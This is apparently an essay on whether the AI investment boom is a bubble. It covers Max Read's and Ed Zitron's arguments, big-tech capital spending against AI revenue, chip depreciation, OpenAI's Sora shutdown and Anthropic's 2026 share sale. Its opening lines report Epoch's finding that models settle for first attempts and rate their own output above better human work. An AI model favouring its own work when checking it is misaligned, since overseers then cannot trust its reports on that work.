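Epoch found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check their own work.

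## Is the investment boom a bubble?

In a bubble, prices or investment rise far above what later earnings can support, so nobody can be certain they are in one until those earnings are known. Read has said much less about data centers and chips than about what AI resembles, and most of the calculations in this debate come from other people.

Read first compared the AI boom to crypto. In early 2023, he watched technology reporters move on to AI from web3, which was crumbling as interest rates rose to 4.5%. In his CJR interview two years later, he was still asking why AI's promises deserved more trust than crypto's.

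That is a good question to put to promoters, because people who were badly wrong about one technology deserve less trust about the next. It is weaker as an argument about AI itself. People bought crypto tokens largely in the hope of selling them for more, so demand shrank when prices fell. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without owning any part of OpenAI, and they would have no reason to stop if the company's valuation halved. Most of them pay nothing, though, so their use of it doesn't show that the investment will be profitable.

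Read later compared AI to deindustrialization and the internet, whose most striking effects he thought were social and political. Anyone who watched only the headline economic figures might have missed those effects, because American output kept growing while factory towns declined. A reader who works in technology replied that some factories had survived by going from 1,000 workers to 100 who ran the robots, and that nobody yet knew how to become one of the 100.

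The dispute over data centers fits the comparison with deindustrialization. By July 2026 local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), and AI had become an issue in that year's elections. Productivity figures wouldn't capture these political effects. But deindustrialization didn't attract investment the way AI has, so it can't be used to judge whether AI's investors will get their money back. The internet is a better comparison for that.

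Read rejects predictions of both a singularity and a crash that exposes AI as a sham. The dot-com crash did not expose the internet as a sham, but the Nasdaq, where many internet companies traded, fell 78% over two and a half years, according to Wolf Street's *Is it Really Different this Time?* (2025). Thousands of companies disappeared, and a US recession began about a year in. Even if Read is right that no crash will settle the argument about AI, people could still lose much of their savings in one.

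### The cost of another video

Read came closest to addressing the business case in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a TikTok-style feed of AI-generated videos. In *Can OpenAI build a social network?*, he noted that OpenAI had never turned a profit but would take in about $12.7 billion that year. That was about $16 for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Meta had taken in $164 billion the year before, though from several apps with far more users in total. Read thought the gap helped explain why OpenAI wanted a feed where it could sell advertising.

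Max Read overstated how few ChatGPT users pay. He wrote that 99.75% of its weekly users had no subscription, which would leave only two million subscribers. A few months earlier, Zitron had counted 15.5 million in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, or about 2% of 800 million weekly users.

Read's better point was that the more people used Sora, the more OpenAI had to pay for computing, as with ChatGPT, while Instagram and TikTok get their videos from users for free. He thought Sora might turn OpenAI into another Meta, or might fail because of the technology's economics.

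OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026 and turned toward business customers. Defector's *Now that OpenAI has terminated Sora* described it as one of several products that had used up computing power on things people didn't want, so weak demand, as well as cost, probably contributed to the shutdown.

### Zitron's case for a collapse

Zitron sees the same problem across the whole industry and expects a collapse. In July 2025 he compared the largest technology companies' capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as data centers and chips, with estimates of what they would earn from AI.

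| Company | Planned capital spending, 2025 | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $105 billion | $5 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $13 billion, including $10 billion from OpenAI |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $7.7 billion at most |
| Meta | $72 billion | $2–3 billion |

The four companies together planned to spend $332 billion and had less than $29 billion in AI revenue.

Zitron also worried that the AI industry depended on so few buyers. More than three-quarters of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, at a price that barely covered the cost of running the servers. Five companies accounted for about 42% of sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, made up about 35% of the value of the US stock market. If one or two big buyers cut their orders, people who had never knowingly invested in AI could lose money through their pensions.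 The introduction to Bateman and Zitron's debate adds the risks of a recession and of financial trouble spreading to other countries.

People often remind Zitron that Amazon once lost money too. He responds by revisiting "Amazon.bomb", a 1999 Barron's article published after Amazon had lost $125 million in a year. The article questioned whether Amazon could beat rivals such as Walmart, but not whether people wanted to shop online. Amazon was reliably profitable by 2003. Zitron is right that Amazon is a poor precedent for companies that each spend close to $100 billion a year.

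The dependence on a few buyers is hard to dismiss, but Zitron's comparison of spending with revenue is rough. He counts all of the companies' capital spending as AI spending, although Amazon's includes warehouses and all four companies run data centers for other purposes. He gives little weight to revenue that AI earns indirectly, for instance by improving Meta's advertising. He also wrote that agents didn't work and never would, a claim that Claude Code has since disproved.

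### What $700 billion a year costs

The spending has nearly doubled since then. In late 2025, the same four companies put their total for the year at about $370 billion, according to AI News' *The AI Data Center Boom Is Warping the US Economy* (2025). By February, they had announced $650 billion for 2026, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the big cloud companies' total would probably top $700 billion.

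Companies subtract this spending from their profits gradually, over the useful life of the assets, as a yearly charge called depreciation. For example, $700 billion written off over five years costs $140 billion a year, not counting electricity or staff. If three quarters of the money went to AI, AI's share of the charge would be $105 billion a year.

This is more favorable to the companies than Zitron's method, which compares the full price of equipment that lasts for years with sales over much shorter periods. But the charges grow with each year of spending, and if the companies spent $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be writing off $700 billion a year.

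In September 2026, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow put AI revenue at $50 billion against $1 trillion of spending (Rijo, 2026). Spread over five years, $1 trillion of equipment costs $200 billion a year. If the $50 billion is a yearly figure, revenue would have to quadruple to cover the equipment alone.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, the annual depreciation charge on $700 billion rises from $140 billion to $233 billion, although the companies have spent the same amount of cash. The investor Michael Burry thinks companies overestimate how long their chips will last. *Top Economist Warns That AI Data Center Investments Are “Digital Lettuce”* quotes his estimate that by 2028 Oracle will overstate its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. The lettuce in the title refers to how quickly chips lose their value. The comparison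 exaggerates a little, because a company can move an old chip to easier work when a better one comes out.

The money eventually has to come from customers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that generative AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to In Other News (2026), a digest of press articles. The same October issue links to a report on Wall Street banks struggling with soaring AI bills. Those bills are income for AI companies, but banks won't pay them forever if they get nothing back. The payoff may take decades, as it did with electricity, but today's chips will have worn out long before then.

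Some AI investors worry about this. Alex Davis, whose investment firm Disruptive has backed the boom aggressively, told his investors to expect a "significant financing crisis" in speculative data centers as soon as 2027 or 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. He thought too many companies were building data centers they would not use themselves.

### What a crash would leave behind

Other people expect a bubble but think it will do some good. The economist Carlota Perez found that new general-purpose technologies tend to produce a bubble before a revolution. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in March 2026 that her work had shaped his view of AI six months earlier. His examples are canals, railroads and the dot-com boom. Companies can't match their building to future demand, so they build too much. Investors lose money, but other people get to use what the companies built.

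The venture capitalist Albert Wenger takes a similar view on his blog, Continuations. He puts the chance of a major correction at about 75% but thinks the technology is "entirely real", and points out that the web survived the dot-com crash even though Pets.com did not. *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026), from the enthusiast newsletter AI For Humans, called over-investment in AI "a good thing".

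In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) recalled a startup founder selling office chairs for $50 and servers for $250 on a San Francisco sidewalk in 2001. Doctorow thought the most important thing the crash left behind was the many young people who had dropped out of university for dot-com jobs and learned to build websites at their employers' expense.

After an AI crash, the chips would lose value within a few years, whereas railroad tracks lasted for decades. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips, and anyone with a copy of a trained model could keep running it. A glut of computing power would also lower rental prices. This would be bad for the owners, but hospitals and small companies could rent computing power for less.

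AI could also be very useful and still be a poor investment. Fortune compared the business with airlines, which have high expenses, intense competition and small margins. In February 2026 Evans described investors selling shares in one industry after another for fear that AI would damage it, while also worrying that spending on AI wouldn't pay off. Both fears could be right, since AI could ruin many software companies while competition kept its price too low to pay for the chips.

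Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, rejects this consolation. He thinks bubbles are always destructive and benefit only the wealthiest people. He has a point about who bears the losses, because cheap computing for a startup in 2030 doesn't help someone whose pension collapsed just before retirement. But a bubble can do a lot of damage and still leave something useful.

Read's comparison with the internet puts his view closer to Thompson's than to Zitron's, but he is not very optimistic. In 2023 he said AI would make life harder, stupider and more annoying for "all of us".

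### Anthropic's share sale

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article.

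The sale makes Marcus's forecast in *The AI bubble is all over now, baby* look bad. He suggested that the bubble might have peaked in September 2025 and would probably fall apart in 2026, though perhaps gradually.

But a high share price doesn't rule out a bubble, because prices are high in a bubble too. The Nasdaq was at a record just before its 78% fall. Anthropic's price also came from trading in a small part of the company. The first-day figures imply about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered only about 5%. The price rose from under $83 to about $120 in less than two weeks, which added more than $600 billion to the company's value. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's prospects had improved that much.

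High valuations can also make other companies look more profitable. Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and when new investors pay more for a private company, its existing shareholders may have to record a gain. An analysis quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) found that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion in gains from outside their ordinary business in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the total earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12%. Anyone who uses those earnings to justify high share prices is therefore relying partly on other high valuations.

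Broader measures are also inconclusive. Storm reports in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the Shiller ratio, which compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years, was above 40 in November 2025. It had been that high only once before, around the dot-com peak. But in September 2025, Deutsche Bank found the market "more sober" in many ways than in the late 1990s, according to Fortune (2025).

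OpenAI seems to be doing less well than Anthropic. The Fortune article that gave Anthropic's December share price mainly covered reports that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. Revenue still rises at a steady growth rate, but it may not rise fast enough for a company that has promised to spend far more than it earns. If OpenAI is losing customers to Anthropic, its trouble is weak evidence about overall demand for AI.

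### Read's forecasts for 2026

Read expected the excitement over agents to bottom out in late 2026 or early 2027, as people found the agents' limits and got used to them. Stock market falls in the autumn gave his prediction some support. Chinese AI shares fell in October, and on October 29 Alphabet had the worst day in its history, losing about $500 billion in value within hours, according to AI For Humans.

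But Read was forecasting a mood rather than a share price, and three weeks later investors were buying into Anthropic. People hadn't grown used to AI either. It proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and much of the public was angry or frightened rather than bored. The low he described had not arrived by early December, though his forecast runs until early 2027.

Read based his claim that opinion was converging on "transformative but not apocalyptic" partly on enthusiasts talking less about AGI, but that didn't last. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported that in November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%.

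These forecasts count against Read's remark about AGI more than against his main claim. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and someone can expect such a system without expecting a catastrophe.

Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is harder to reconcile with a convergence, because politicians don't usually try to ban something they expect to turn out like the internet. The bill would outlaw even systems that only have certain "precursor" traits, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law, and by November Casar's priority was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.
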